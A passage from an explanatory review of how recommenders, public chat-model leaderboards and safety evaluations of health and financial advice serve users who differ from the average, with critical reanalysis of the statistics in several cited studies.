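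PAIR's benefit depended on the underlying model. With matrix factorisation, a simple method that describes each user and item by a list of numbers, PAIR increased recall by 20% overall and by 23% for niche users, averaged over the three datasets. Matrix factorisation without PAIR was therefore an aggregation failure, since niche users could have had better recommendations without making them worse for users as a whole. With LightGCN, overall recall rose by only 1.2% and niche recall by about 1.5%, nearly all of it on Yelp.

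Changing the model made a bigger difference. Switching from matrix factorisation to LightGCN, with no special weights, raised niche recall by 67% on Gowalla and more than doubled it on Yelp. It is unclear how much the extra weight for active users adds, because with matrix factorisation, weighting by item popularity alone did equally well on Gowalla and slightly better on Yelp.

Some cruder remedies hurt the people they are supposed to help. One method penalises a model for giving higher scores to popular items. With matrix factorisation on Gowalla, it increased the share of places that appeared in at least one user's list from 66% to 79%. But the obscure places it recommended were usually the wrong ones, and niche recall fell from 0.120 to 0.038.

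### Steering by each user's taste for popular items

Schirmer and colleagues adjust recommendations in whichever direction each user needs. Their method, SPREE, works on an already trained model:

1. They build artificial histories that contain only very popular items and others that contain only very unpopular ones.
2. They run both sets through the model and record its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents popularity.
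3. A small second model estimates from a user's activations whether the recommendations will be too popular or too obscure, and by how much.
4. They shift the activations along the popularity direction by a matching amount before the model produces its list.

At the strongest setting tested that lowered NDCG by no more than 10%, SPREE reduced the popularity calibration error by 4% on Foursquare visits in Tokyo, 16% on MovieLens 1M, and 9% on both a larger MovieLens set and a set of beer reviews. Most of the error therefore remained. Accuracy changed little on Foursquare and MovieLens 1M and improved slightly on the beer reviews.

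Pushing everyone towards less popular items by the same amount increased the error by 143% on Foursquare and 106% on MovieLens 1M. It helped only on the larger MovieLens set, where it reduced the error by 10%. This approach treats every user as overexposed to popular items, so it too is fitted to an average user. SPREE left the overall popularity of the recommendations almost unchanged, so it mostly moved some users towards more popular items and others towards less popular ones.

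### Age, gender and country

Niche users are a subgroup defined by taste, while Ekstrand and colleagues (2018) studied demographic subgroups. They found that accuracy differed between men and women on two datasets and between age groups on one. In *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021) repeated the analysis on MovieLens 1M and data from about 359,000 users of the music service Last.fm. Accuracy was lower for women than for men and fell as users got older. It was also higher for listeners from countries with many users in the data, but didn't follow national income.

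They then trained a model to predict each person's NDCG from activity, taste for popular items and demographic traits. Activity was the best predictor on both datasets, followed by taste for popular items and then age. Activity also differed by age and gender. When they divided Last.fm users into seven levels of activity, 17% of those aged 18 or under were in the top level, compared with 9% of those aged 34 or over. The top level included 16% of men and 11% of women.

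Activity and taste therefore probably explain part of the demographic gaps, but there is no good evidence that they explain all of them. Age still helped to predict accuracy when the model included all the other predictors, and a ranking of predictors doesn't show how large a gap remains. Adjusting for activity can also hide harm, because older listeners may use a service less partly because it recommends the wrong music.

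If some groups did worse only because the training data contained too few of them, balancing the data should close the gaps. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) tested this on a recommender built from a language model. Balancing by age narrowed the gap between age groups at little cost to overall accuracy. But balancing by gender increased the gap in hit rate from 0.45 to 1.21 percentage points and lowered overall accuracy. (The hit rate is the share of tests in which the hidden item appears in the top ten.)

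### Reporting the spread across users

*Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (2023) recommends that researchers publish more than a mean, which could expose many of these problems. In the example at the start of this section, reporting the score for the worst-served tenth of users would show that it fell from 0.10 to 0.05. A developer could then reject the update or look for a version that keeps most of the majority's gain.

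This doesn't reduce accuracy, but it needs more data per user. Many replays hide only one item from each person, so everyone's hit rate is either 0 or 1. If every user had the same 30% chance of a hit, 70% of users would score 0 and 30% would score 1. The report would show a wide spread even though the system served everyone equally well.

Averaging within groups removes much of this noise. Suppose 604 people, a tenth of the users in MovieLens 1M, have a true hit rate of 10%. With one hidden item each, the measured rate would usually be within about 2.4 percentage points of 10%. A drop to 5% would be easy to detect, but a drop to 9% could well be chance. The researcher also has to choose the groups in advance, and a group's average can hide different results for a smaller group within it.

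### What people never saw

Logs record reactions only to items people came across, and people had far more chances to come across popular ones. Suppose a viewer would love ten obscure films but has never heard of any of them. None of the ten can be among the logged items hidden for testing, so a recommender that suggests them scores zero. A recommender that suggests ten hits may well score above zero, because the viewer has probably watched some of them already. Tests that replay logs therefore tend to underestimate both how much users with uncommon tastes lose and how much a remedy helps them.

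Inverse propensity weighting, which Liu and colleagues used as a comparison, can correct part of this bias. It gives an interaction more weight if the user was unlikely to see the item. If only one user in 50 was shown a film, each viewing counts 50 times. The method can't help with a film that no one was shown, because there are no viewings to reweight. The probabilities are also usually guesses, and Liu and colleagues used each item's popularity as their guess.

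Using the user's history as the target has the same weakness. If a service mostly showed someone popular films for years, that person's history will look mainstream, and a calibrated list will be mainstream too. People may also click for reasons other than their own taste. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided interacting with it, to influence what other people would see.

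Finally, the people a system serves worst may be missing from its logs or look satisfied in them. Neophytou and colleagues describe an earlier finding that people who thought a search engine was poor stopped using it for most purposes but kept using it for very easy searches. Those searches succeeded, so their measured satisfaction was high. Researchers also remove users with short histories, because there is too little data to hold some back for testing. Kalra and Daniil's final dataset kept 5,424 of the 68,091 people who had rated a book on Book-Crossing. Someone who gave up after a few bad recommendations would probably not be among them.

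## What leaderboard votes show about the best model for everyone

Unlike recommenders, which are meant to give different people different lists, a public leaderboard of chat models gives everyone the same ranking, although its voters ask for very different things.

### From votes to one ranking

The best-known leaderboard is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, describe how it turns votes into a ranking:

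1. A visitor compares answers from two unnamed models and picks a winner or declares a tie.
2. The platform decides which models to pair. It favours pairs whose results will do most to narrow the uncertainty in the scores.
3. It fits one Bradley–Terry score per model to everybody's votes. Each vote has a weight of 1 divided by how often its pair comes up.
4. It sorts the models by score and shows a tie where the margins of error overlap.

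The weights make every pair count equally, rather than in proportion to how often it came up. Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda count under this condition.

Arena has published 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted the prompts by topic and found that about 30% concerned programming and software development. The leaderboard's average user therefore probably programs more than most people who use chat assistants. Over 1,000 prompts were just greetings, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner for 79% of these, although the two answers often barely differed, so many of these votes must be noise.

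The votes are also an imperfect measure of correctness. Jung and colleagues used two language models to check answers to maths questions with a definite solution. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one 74% of the time.

### A separate ranking for each voter

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tested how well the overall ranking represents individual voters. They used an older Arena dataset that records who cast each vote, and kept the 115 of 13,383 people who had voted at least 25 times. They ranked up to 20 models for each person and calculated each ranking's Spearman correlation with the overall ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

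They built the rankings in two ways, using the Bradley–Terry model and Elo. In Elo, a system from chess, every AI model starts with the same score and each vote moves points from the loser to the winner.

| | Elo | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation with the overall ranking | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Lowest and highest | −0.32 and 0.90 | −0.55 and 0.75 |
| Voters with a correlation below 0.5 | 70% | 94% |

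Each person cast too few votes to support the conclusion by Gârbacea and colleagues that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading for model selection" for most users. The 115 voters submitted an average of 59 different prompts each. Two models answer each prompt, so each of the 20 models appears about 6 times per voter. Someone with 25 votes sees each model 2.5 times on average and compares at most 25 of the 190 possible pairs.

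A rough calculation shows how much divergence noise could cause. Suppose that all voters have identical preferences and that the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of s. If each model appears n times and a single vote has a variance of v, the expected correlation between one voter's ranking and the true ranking is about

√( s² / (s² + v/n) )

If s is 15 percentage points, v is about 0.23, and the expected correlation is 0.61 for 6 appearances per model and 0.45 for 2.5. The observed 0.43 is close to this range, even though the calculation assumes that voters don't disagree. The real spread of win rates may have been larger, and noise would then explain less, but a correlation of 0.43 is weak evidence that these voters wanted different models.

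The natural way to check a voter's ranking is to compare it with a second ranking based on new votes from the same person. Under the same assumptions, the two rankings would have a correlation of only 0.37 with 6 appearances per model, so the overall ranking would predict someone's next votes better than their own past votes would. *Personalized Benchmarking* reports no such check in its main text.

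The Bradley–Terry figure of 0.04 comes from the same votes, so it needs another explanation. If Elo can recover part of a shared ranking from these votes, a method that finds none of it has probably failed. Bradley–Terry fits are prone to this when data are scarce, because they give every unbeaten model, even one with only two votes, an infinite score, or whatever large number the software stops at. Gârbacea and colleagues instead suggest that Elo smooths scores towards the aggregate while Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences. However, each voter's Elo scores start out equal and use only that voter's choices, so the overall order doesn't affect them.

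The researchers also predicted voters' scores from the topics and writing style of their prompts. The error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley–Terry than when predicting the average score for every voter. This would be better evidence of real differences, but the test covered only 18 voters, and the researchers chose their predictor's design based on its error on those same 18.

### Votes that cancel, and votes by language

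In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed 89,193 Arena votes that had a clear winner, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They argue that the overall ranking is a poor guide to individual votes because it merges groups with conflicting preferences, and that language is the most important division between those groups.

The paper's first piece of evidence is that most votes cancel, meaning that another voter compared the same two models and made the opposite choice. The share of cancelled votes is "nearly two-thirds" in the abstract but 72.28% in the text. Counting ties in the total doesn't reconcile the figures, since that would lower 72% to 59%. The text's figure is safer because it comes with an explicit definition, but the choice makes little difference. The more popular model in a pair wins 64% of the votes on average if 72% cancel,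 compared with 67% if two-thirds cancel.

Neither figure shows that voters belong to opposed groups. If every voter had the same 64% chance of choosing the stronger model, 72% of votes would still cancel. Arena also often pairs models of similar rank, which raises the share of votes that cancel.

Moondra and colleagues add that only 50 points separated the top 50 models on Arena's website, which they convert to a 53% chance that the first beats the fiftieth. On the standard Elo scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, the chance would be 57%. The models are close by either figure, so a voter who follows the leaderboard to a model that suits them less well may lose very little, unless groups with strong and opposite preferences are cancelling each other out in the scores.

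To look for such groups, they divided the votes by language, language family, task and combinations of these, and fitted a separate ranking to each of the 388 resulting sets. Rankings for single languages had much larger gaps between models than the overall ranking and gave higher probabilities to the actual winners. Rankings for tasks alone were similar to the overall one. The researchers concluded that people agree within languages but not across them.

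They measured this agreement on the same votes they used to fit each ranking, which makes small groups look more consistent than they are. The smallest groups had 50 votes on 52 models, or about two appearances per model. Moondra and colleagues give an example from Italian creative writing, where one vote favoured Llama 4 Maverick over GPT-4.1 mini and another favoured o3 over a Nova model. No vote linked the two pairs, but the formula still ranked all four models. The gaps between randomly chosen groups of votes were smaller than the gaps between languages, which is some evidence of a real effect if the random groups were equally small.

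Speakers of different languages may also prefer different models for reasons other than taste. Polish speakers, for example, may prefer a model because it writes better Polish. Giving them a model that writes worse Polish would still be an aggregation failure, but one that is easy to fix, because the system can tell the language from the prompt and needs to know nothing else about the user.

### Why five rankings fit almost every vote

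Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the single ranking with a small set of rankings. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the actual winner a high enough probability of winning, apparently at least 65% for their main result. The overall ranking covers 21% of votes, and five rankings together cover over 96%. They infer that the vast majority of users fall into one of five "preference clusters".

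The inference fails because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings fits it. A ranking that puts the models in random order and gives the higher one a 99% chance of winning every comparison would cover about half of all votes by luck. Five independent rankings like this would miss a vote only when all five are wrong, which happens 1 time in 32, so together they would cover 97%.

The overall ranking does badly for a related reason. It gives probabilities near 50% to closely matched pairs, and a prediction of 55% can never cover a vote. Multiplying every model's score by a large number would keep the order the same, but the ranking would then cover every vote won by the higher-ranked model, which is probably more than half of them.

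The rankings the method selects fit this explanation. One portfolio of five consists of the rankings for Thai, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese maths, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge. None of the five comes from English votes, although English is by far the most common language in the data. Small groups tend to produce extreme rankings, which cover more votes.

A fairer test would use a new prompt's language and topic to choose a ranking before anyone votes, then check whether that ranking predicts the winner better than the overall ranking does.

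The researchers also built portfolios of six models chosen to complement each other. These cover 39% or 61% of votes, depending on the selection method, compared with 21% for the top six on the overall ranking. The percentages are hard to interpret, although offering a few different models is a sensible idea. Each voter compared only two models, so the researchers had to infer which others the voter would have liked from the 388 group rankings and the overall one. The figures also don't seem to share a scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro is first in two of the lists, but alone it covers 16% of votes in one and 11% in the other.

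### Age, ethnicity and politics

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* introduces HUMAINE, a leaderboard with far more votes for each group. Its 23,404 participants in the US and the UK compared 28 models. They chose their own topics and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then picked an overall winner and compared the models on four qualities.

The researchers recruited 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics, and weighted the results to match census data. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so each model appeared about 130 to 190 times per group.

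The researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and supplied the people for this study. They criticise leaderboards for relying on self-selected visitors, and Prolific would benefit if developers agreed. They have published the data, so others can check the results.

A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by 9.3 places on average, so even the age groups mostly agreed with the overall order. An average difference of 2.8 places corresponds to a rank correlation of roughly 0.9.

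Some of this movement is noise, because many of the lower models had almost the same score and small errors can swap their ranks. But the groups were of similar size, so noise should affect age, political and ethnic groups about equally, and the extra movement between age groups probably reflects a real difference. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

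Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of having the highest average score. This doesn't mean that 95.6% of people prefer it. If 52% of 20,000 voters chose one model over another, that model's lead would be practically certain, although 48% chose the other. The overall result can therefore be this certain even when age groups disagree.

Participants rated the two models equal on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, but called a tie only 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner. Ordinary conversations seem to give people little basis for judging safety, so their overall preferences are weak evidence of how safe a model is.

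### Shortlists that leave out no large group

Haghtalab and colleagues keep a single public ranking but change its goal. They assume that people may try several of the top models and keep the one they like. A shortlist of k models is locally stable if, for every model outside it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. For a list of three, the limit is a third of users.

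Suppose 60% of users rank six models A, B, C, D, E, F and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Bradley–Terry scores follow the majority, so the top three are A, B and C. This list is unstable because 40% of users prefer F to all three. Replacing C with F would give everyone their favourite.

Pooled leaderboard votes can't reveal this problem. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population, with ten different rankings, that produces exactly the same result as the first for every pair of models. In that population, everyone's favourite is A, B or C, so the usual top three is ideal. Telling the two populations apart requires several votes from the same person.

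Their method therefore asks each sampled user for a series of comparisons:

1. It looks for a small set of models that represents as many users as possible.
2. It asks users to compare this set with alternative sets, to find out who is still poorly represented.
3. It repeats the search for those users only and adds the new models to the shortlist.
4. To produce a full ranking, it builds shortlists of increasing length and places them one after another.

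The mathematical guarantee is weak. For a shortlist of k models, it allows slightly more than 16/k of users to prefer an outside model to every model on the list, so it rules out nothing when k is 16 or less. For a full ranking, the bound is at least four times as loose.

The method did better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took the top 20 models in the Arena data and created artificial users whose preferences clustered around the rankings for 20 categories of prompt. The method's rankings were stable at every length. The ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking failed only for lists of four and five models when users stayed very close to their category's ranking, only for lists of five when they varied more, and never when they varied a great deal. The existing kind of leaderboard therefore already produced good shortlists in most of the simulated cases, but artificial users built from category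 averages can't show how much real individuals differ.

### Mixtures of models

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ranking with a lottery that gives each model a probability of answering. A lottery is maximal if no model beats it more than half the time in the pooled votes. The method applies the game behind Nash learning to whole models instead of single answers.

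A maximal lottery can still neglect a group, because it uses pooled win rates. One of their examples has three models and two languages:

| Comparison | Win rate among English speakers | Win rate among Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against model 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 2 against model 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 1 against model 3 | 80% | 20% |

If English speakers cast more than half of the votes, model 1 beats both other models overall, so the maximal lottery always selects it. Spanish speakers then get a model that loses to model 3 in 80% of their comparisons.

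A robust lottery protects the worst-served group by using the mixture of models whose lowest win rate, across every group and every rival model, is as high as possible. Here, the lottery uses model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third of the time. This raises the lowest win rate from 20% to 40%, but English speakers' own lowest win rate falls from 50% to 40%. If the system can see the language of the prompt, it can use a separate lottery for each language and guarantee both groups a 50% win rate.

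Designers can also choose less protection through a setting between 0 and 1, which limits how far the groups' assumed shares may differ from their actual shares. A value of 0 gives the ordinary maximal lottery, and 1 protects each group fully, however small.

Khalaf and colleagues tested robust lotteries on Arena votes for 23 models in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. They fitted the lotteries to 80% of the votes and measured win rates on the rest. The ordinary maximal lottery nearly always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust ones spread the probability over several models. As the lotteries were made more robust, win rates rose for the worst-served languages and fell modestly for the best-served. Results for ethnic groups in the HUMAINE data were similar.

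This result comes from held-out votes, so it is better evidence of real differences between languages than the close fits that Moondra and colleagues found. Some of the gain may still come from not relying on one model that did well by chance. The win rate fell by about 6 percentage points from the fitting votes to the held-out votes with the ordinary lottery, but by about 2 with full protection.

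Their examples of reversed preferences are less convincing. In four of the five most divided pairs of models, English speakers preferred one model while Polish, Russian and Chinese speakers all preferred the other. One of these results relies on only five votes from Chinese speakers. If two models were equally good in every language, speakers of the other three languages would all disagree with English speakers one time in eight by chance, and the researchers selected these examples from 253 pairs.

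### Rankings that users define

Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets people decide which votes matter to them. They sorted the Arena prompts into 400 narrow topics within 53 broader ones. A user can select and weight topics, see the models' win rates on each topic, and open the prompts behind a result.

For many broad topics, the ranking of models is close to the overall ranking. The correlation between the two was over 0.93 for home maintenance. It was lower for simple factual queries (0.76) and web design code (0.70), and lowest for data processing and analysis (0.60). None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in maths, where it won 138 votes and lost 30. A company that needs a model for data processing or maths would choose badly if it followed the overall ranking.

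Ten people who had developed or evaluated AI models tried the interface in 45-minute sessions. Several removed topics that didn't fit their needs. One, who was choosing a model for maths education, kept high-school and early undergraduate topics and left out more advanced ones. Another noticed that a model had won every vote in a maths education category, but ignored the result because there were so few votes. The trial didn't test whether the interface helped anyone choose a better model.

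Rankings on narrow topics again rely on small samples. The Arena data contain about 98,000 votes with a winner across 400 topics, so the average topic has about 250 votes, and each model appears in about nine of them. The interface also ranks models by other people's votes on the chosen topics, so a programmer who likes long explanations still gets a ranking that reflects what most voters with programming questions preferred.

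### How much the rankings really differ

The three studies that break up the overall ranking agree that the order of models depends on who votes. They disagree about how much. The amount of data behind each ranking probably accounts for a large part of this, as a comparison that includes the topic rankings suggests:

| Ranking for | Average appearances per model | Agreement with the overall ranking |
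|---|---|---|
| One voter (Gârbacea and colleagues) | About 6 | Correlation of 0.43 (Elo) or 0.04 (Bradley–Terry) |
| One broad topic (Jung and colleagues) | About 70 | Correlation from 0.60 to over 0.93 |
| One demographic group (*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*) | About 130 to 190 | Average shift of 1.3 to 2.8 places out of 28 |

Moondra and colleagues report strong disagreement between languages, but in their smallest groups each model appeared only about twice. Rankings based on more data agree better with the overall ranking, which is what we would expect if much of the apparent disagreement were noise. We would also expect this if individuals differed more than groups do, and the repeated surveys described earlier suggest that they do. Measuring how much each explanation contributes would require repeated votes from the same people.

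The studies also differ on how much rankings vary by task. Moondra and colleagues found that rankings by task resembled the overall ranking, whereas Jung and colleagues found large differences for a few topics. This may be because the first study used ten broad task labels and the second used 53 topics. A label such as "code" could hide the difference between designing a web page and processing a table of data.

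There is more agreement about first place. Gemini 2.5 Pro led both the 2025 Arena votes and HUMAINE, although Arena relies on self-selected visitors and HUMAINE on a paid panel weighted to match the census. Someone who knew nothing about their own needs could therefore reasonably have started with it. The case for choosing another model is strongest for people who can name a relevant way they differ from the average user, such as working with data or writing in Polish.

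None of the three studies measures how much such a person gains by switching. A model that wins 60% of a group's votes could be slightly more pleasant to read, or the only one that solves the group's problems.

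## What tests of advice show when the judge knows who asked

Leaderboard votes record which answer people liked, but not what happened to anyone who followed it. Researchers who test advice try to approximate those outcomes by estimating how risky an answer is for the person who asked. In context-blind evaluation, the judge sees only the question and the answer, so it must imagine a typical reader. Context-aware evaluation also gives the judge a description of the actual user.

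### The same answer for three kinds of client

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, compared the two kinds of evaluation on health and financial advice:

1. They used Reddit posts to produce 48 questions on topics such as debt, drinking and caring for a parent. None of the questions contained personal details.
2. People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile covers 14 facts, including age, income, health and social support. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation.
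3. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing the profiles.
4. Another model, OpenAI's o3, judged each answer with and without a profile. It rated how likely harm was, how severe it would be and how well the answer guarded against it. It then gave an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe).

The table averages the scores over the three assistants. The answers are the same in every column.

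| | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Finance | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

For highly vulnerable clients, the score fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge was given their context. For clients with low vulnerability, the context-blind score was if anything too cautious. The context-blind judge therefore seems to have scored the advice as if it were for someone of low to medium vulnerability.

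One of the questions is how someone who dislikes gyms and expensive diet plans should lose weight. An assistant advised weighing yourself once or twice a week, measuring your waist every two weeks, and cutting 150 to 200 calories a day if progress stalls. For a healthy but overweight adult, this is cheap, gradual and sound. But one of the invented clients is a 17-year-old girl who has only recently regained a healthy weight after anorexia. Losing weight would be dangerous for her, and regular weighing and measuring could trigger a relapse. The assistant did advise people with a history of disordered eating to check with a professional, but only at the very end of its answer.

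This is an aggregation failure because a better answer was clearly available. Moving the warning to the top would have delayed other readers by a few seconds, much as Daniels's taller doorway does shorter men no harm. An assistant told about the anorexia could have left out the diet plan.

The paper's other case is weaker. A delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt asks whether to save or invest a small inheritance. The assistant suggests putting the money in a savings account while deciding. Kempermann and colleagues call this financially damaging, because the card charges over 20% interest and savings earn about 4%. But a month's delay would cost only about $47, and the assistant then recommends paying off expensive debt.

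### Adding facts to the question

Real users often mention something about themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the client's profile to each question. For each topic, ten professionals ranked the facts by their relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular users of chat assistants ranked the same facts by how likely they would be to mention them. Choosing facts by one ranking rather than the other made no significant difference. On average, the two top-five lists shared 4.5 facts for health topics and 3.75 for financial ones.

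With five facts in the question, the context-aware score for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4. This is the study's most direct evidence of an aggregation failure, because the same assistants gave safer answers once they knew more about the reader. A gap still remained between the scores with and without the full profile. These are the gaps for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Client's vulnerability | Health, no facts | Health, five facts | Finance, no facts | Finance, five facts |
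|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Medium | 1.07 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| High | 2.22 | 1.44 | 1.74 | 0.89 |

With the other two assistants, five facts reduced the gap for highly vulnerable clients to 1.32 in health and to 0.71 and 0.75 in finance.

Kempermann and colleagues conclude that realistic disclosure isn't enough, but the finance figures support this only weakly. The gaps appear to be averages of absolute differences, which ignore whether the profile raised or lowered the score. Random variation in the judge's scores would keep such a gap above zero even if the scores with and without the profile agreed on average. For medium-vulnerability clients in finance, Claude's two mean scores differ by only 0.26, but the reported gap is 0.64. The gap that remains in health is larger and harder to explain by random variation.

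### How far to trust the judge

The judge's instructions probably account for part of the gap. When the judge had a profile, it could take off a point for a highly vulnerable client and add one for a client with strong resources. These adjustments could explain the whole bonus for low-vulnerability clients and up to one of the roughly two points that highly vulnerable clients lost. They could also explain much of the gap that remained after five facts, since the judge could deduct the point however good the answer was. They are a less likely explanation for medium-vulnerability clients, whose health score fell by 0.8.

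A judge who has just read a list of someone's problems may also mark down any answer. The rise from 3 to almost 4 shows that the judge rewarded better answers, but all its scores could still have been too low. Researchers could check this by having experienced advisers write an answer for each client. If the judge gave those answers a 4 as well, researchers could infer little about the assistants from the remaining gap.

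Kempermann and colleagues didn't compare the judge's scores with those of human experts, which they call a fundamental limitation. They also used only three profiles for each topic and level of vulnerability. They asked the professionals to describe the risks that unsafe advice posed to each client, so the profiles may contain more relevant dangers than a typical user's life does.

### Real users and their earlier conversations

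*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) applied nearly the same scoring rules to real conversations. The researchers recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their full chat histories. For 5,657 health conversations from 427 of these people, a model could build a profile of the user from their earlier conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged ChatGPT's answers with and without the profile.

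The judge rated 29.3% of the conversations high-risk (a score of 3 or less) without the user's profile and 44.9% with it. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked low-risk were rated high-risk once the judge saw the profile. The largest increase was in fitness and lifestyle advice, at 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the country. In one case, ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises for muscle tone. The score fell from 6 to 1 when the judge learned of the user's past surgery on the small intestine, which made a serious hernia more likely.

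About 18% of conversations moved into the high-risk band, and fewer than 3% moved out. An inconsistent judge can't explain this difference, because random variation would move about as many conversations out as in. The one-point adjustment for vulnerability, which this judge could also make, doesn't fully explain the result either, because 12% to 15% of conversations lost three points or more.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also point out that the separate ratings for likelihood of harm, severity and safeguards all got worse, although the adjustment doesn't apply to them. They conclude that the judge genuinely reassessed the answers. That conclusion is too strong, because the judge analysed the user's vulnerabilities before giving any of these ratings, which could have made it harsher on all three. It wasn't harsher on every conversation, though, as 11% to 14% scored higher with the profile.

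The percentages don't describe ChatGPT users in general, because these users were paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing platform and the conversations with profiles were riskier than the rest even under context-blind scoring. But the study shows that dangerous combinations of user and question occur among real people, not only in invented profiles.

### Changing the answer instead of the judge

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests for aggregation failure more directly. Its benchmark, PENGUIN, contains 14,000 scenarios about health, money, relationships and other sensitive subjects, half from Reddit and half synthetic. Six models answered each question once with the user's profile and once without it. The judge, GPT-4o, saw the profile both times, so any general tendency to score answers to vulnerable users more harshly should have affected both answers.

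Answers written with the user's profile scored an average of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for answers written without it. Three human annotators rated 350 of the cases, and GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.92. However, the score averages sensitivity to risk, empathy, and how well the answer fits the user's circumstances. An answer written with the profile has an obvious advantage on fit, so the gain in safety alone may be smaller.

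Knowing the profile doesn't guarantee a safe answer either. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tested models that already had the user's profile and found that most were still not safe enough for real use, even after instructions to reason step by step made them safer. (Personal information can also make a harmful request look legitimate, as *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns.)

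Human experts might also disagree with the scoring rules. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) reports interviews with 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners about chatbots' replies to young people in risky situations. It criticises existing tests for relying on unvalidated assumptions about the right reply, such as treating a refusal as appropriate. A judge that rewards warnings and referrals could likewise give a high score to a cautious answer that leaves a frightened teenager without help.

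### What a study of real outcomes would need

None of these studies observed what happened to users afterwards. Bad advice harms only those who act on it, and some of those people might have found the same advice through a search engine.

A trial could randomly assign consenting users to an assistant that knows their relevant circumstances or to one that doesn't. Beforehand, the researchers would need to record each person's vulnerabilities and choose which outcomes to measure, such as relapses, emergency visits or missed debt payments. They would then need to follow everyone for months and have the outcomes assessed by people who don't know which assistant each user had. A third group with no assistant would show whether generic advice leaves people worse off than no advice, or only worse off than tailored advice.

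Such a trial would have to be large. If 5% of highly vulnerable users came to harm with generic advice and 4% with tailored advice, researchers would need about 6,700 highly vulnerable people in each of the two main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one user in ten is highly vulnerable, the researchers would have to screen about 135,000 people to find that many.

### Asking before advising

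An assistant doesn't need a user's profile if it can ask the user for the relevant facts. One question about past eating disorders could have kept the 17-year-old from getting the weight-loss advice, if she had answered honestly.

AI assistants don't always ask patients questions before giving advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tested three models on four medical cases. In 9 of the 12 model-case combinations, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers instructed the models to ask first, none gave self-care advice in the first reply. This behaviour therefore seems easy to change, at least in scripted cases.

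People also seem to like being asked clarifying questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health concerns with two Google assistants. The ordinary assistant asked a clarifying question in 8% of its first replies, and the other, which the researchers had trained to seek context, did so in 88%. Participants found the second more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use in future. The study excluded mental health and measured satisfaction, not safety. The second assistant also had a different layout, which kept its questions apart from its answers. This probably mattered, because in an earlier round almost nobody replied to questions that were mixed into long answers.

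Wu and colleagues' system chooses which fact to ask for next and stops when it estimates that it has enough information. An average of 2.7 questions raised the safety score from 2.86 to 3.77, roughly three quarters of the gain from the full profile. This is more encouraging than the result for five added facts in *Safe for Whom?*, perhaps because the system chose its questions to suit each case. But the users were benchmark profiles, so every question got an answer, whereas real people might refuse to answer.

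The assistant also has to use what it learns. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) describes ten simulated intake interviews conducted by a language model. In six of them, the patient disclosed something relevant to their safety and the model changed the subject without acknowledging it. In one, the patient answered a question about self-harm by saying they sometimes got tired of everything, and the model then asked about concentration. A clinician who got a similar reply followed up on it for six consecutive turns.

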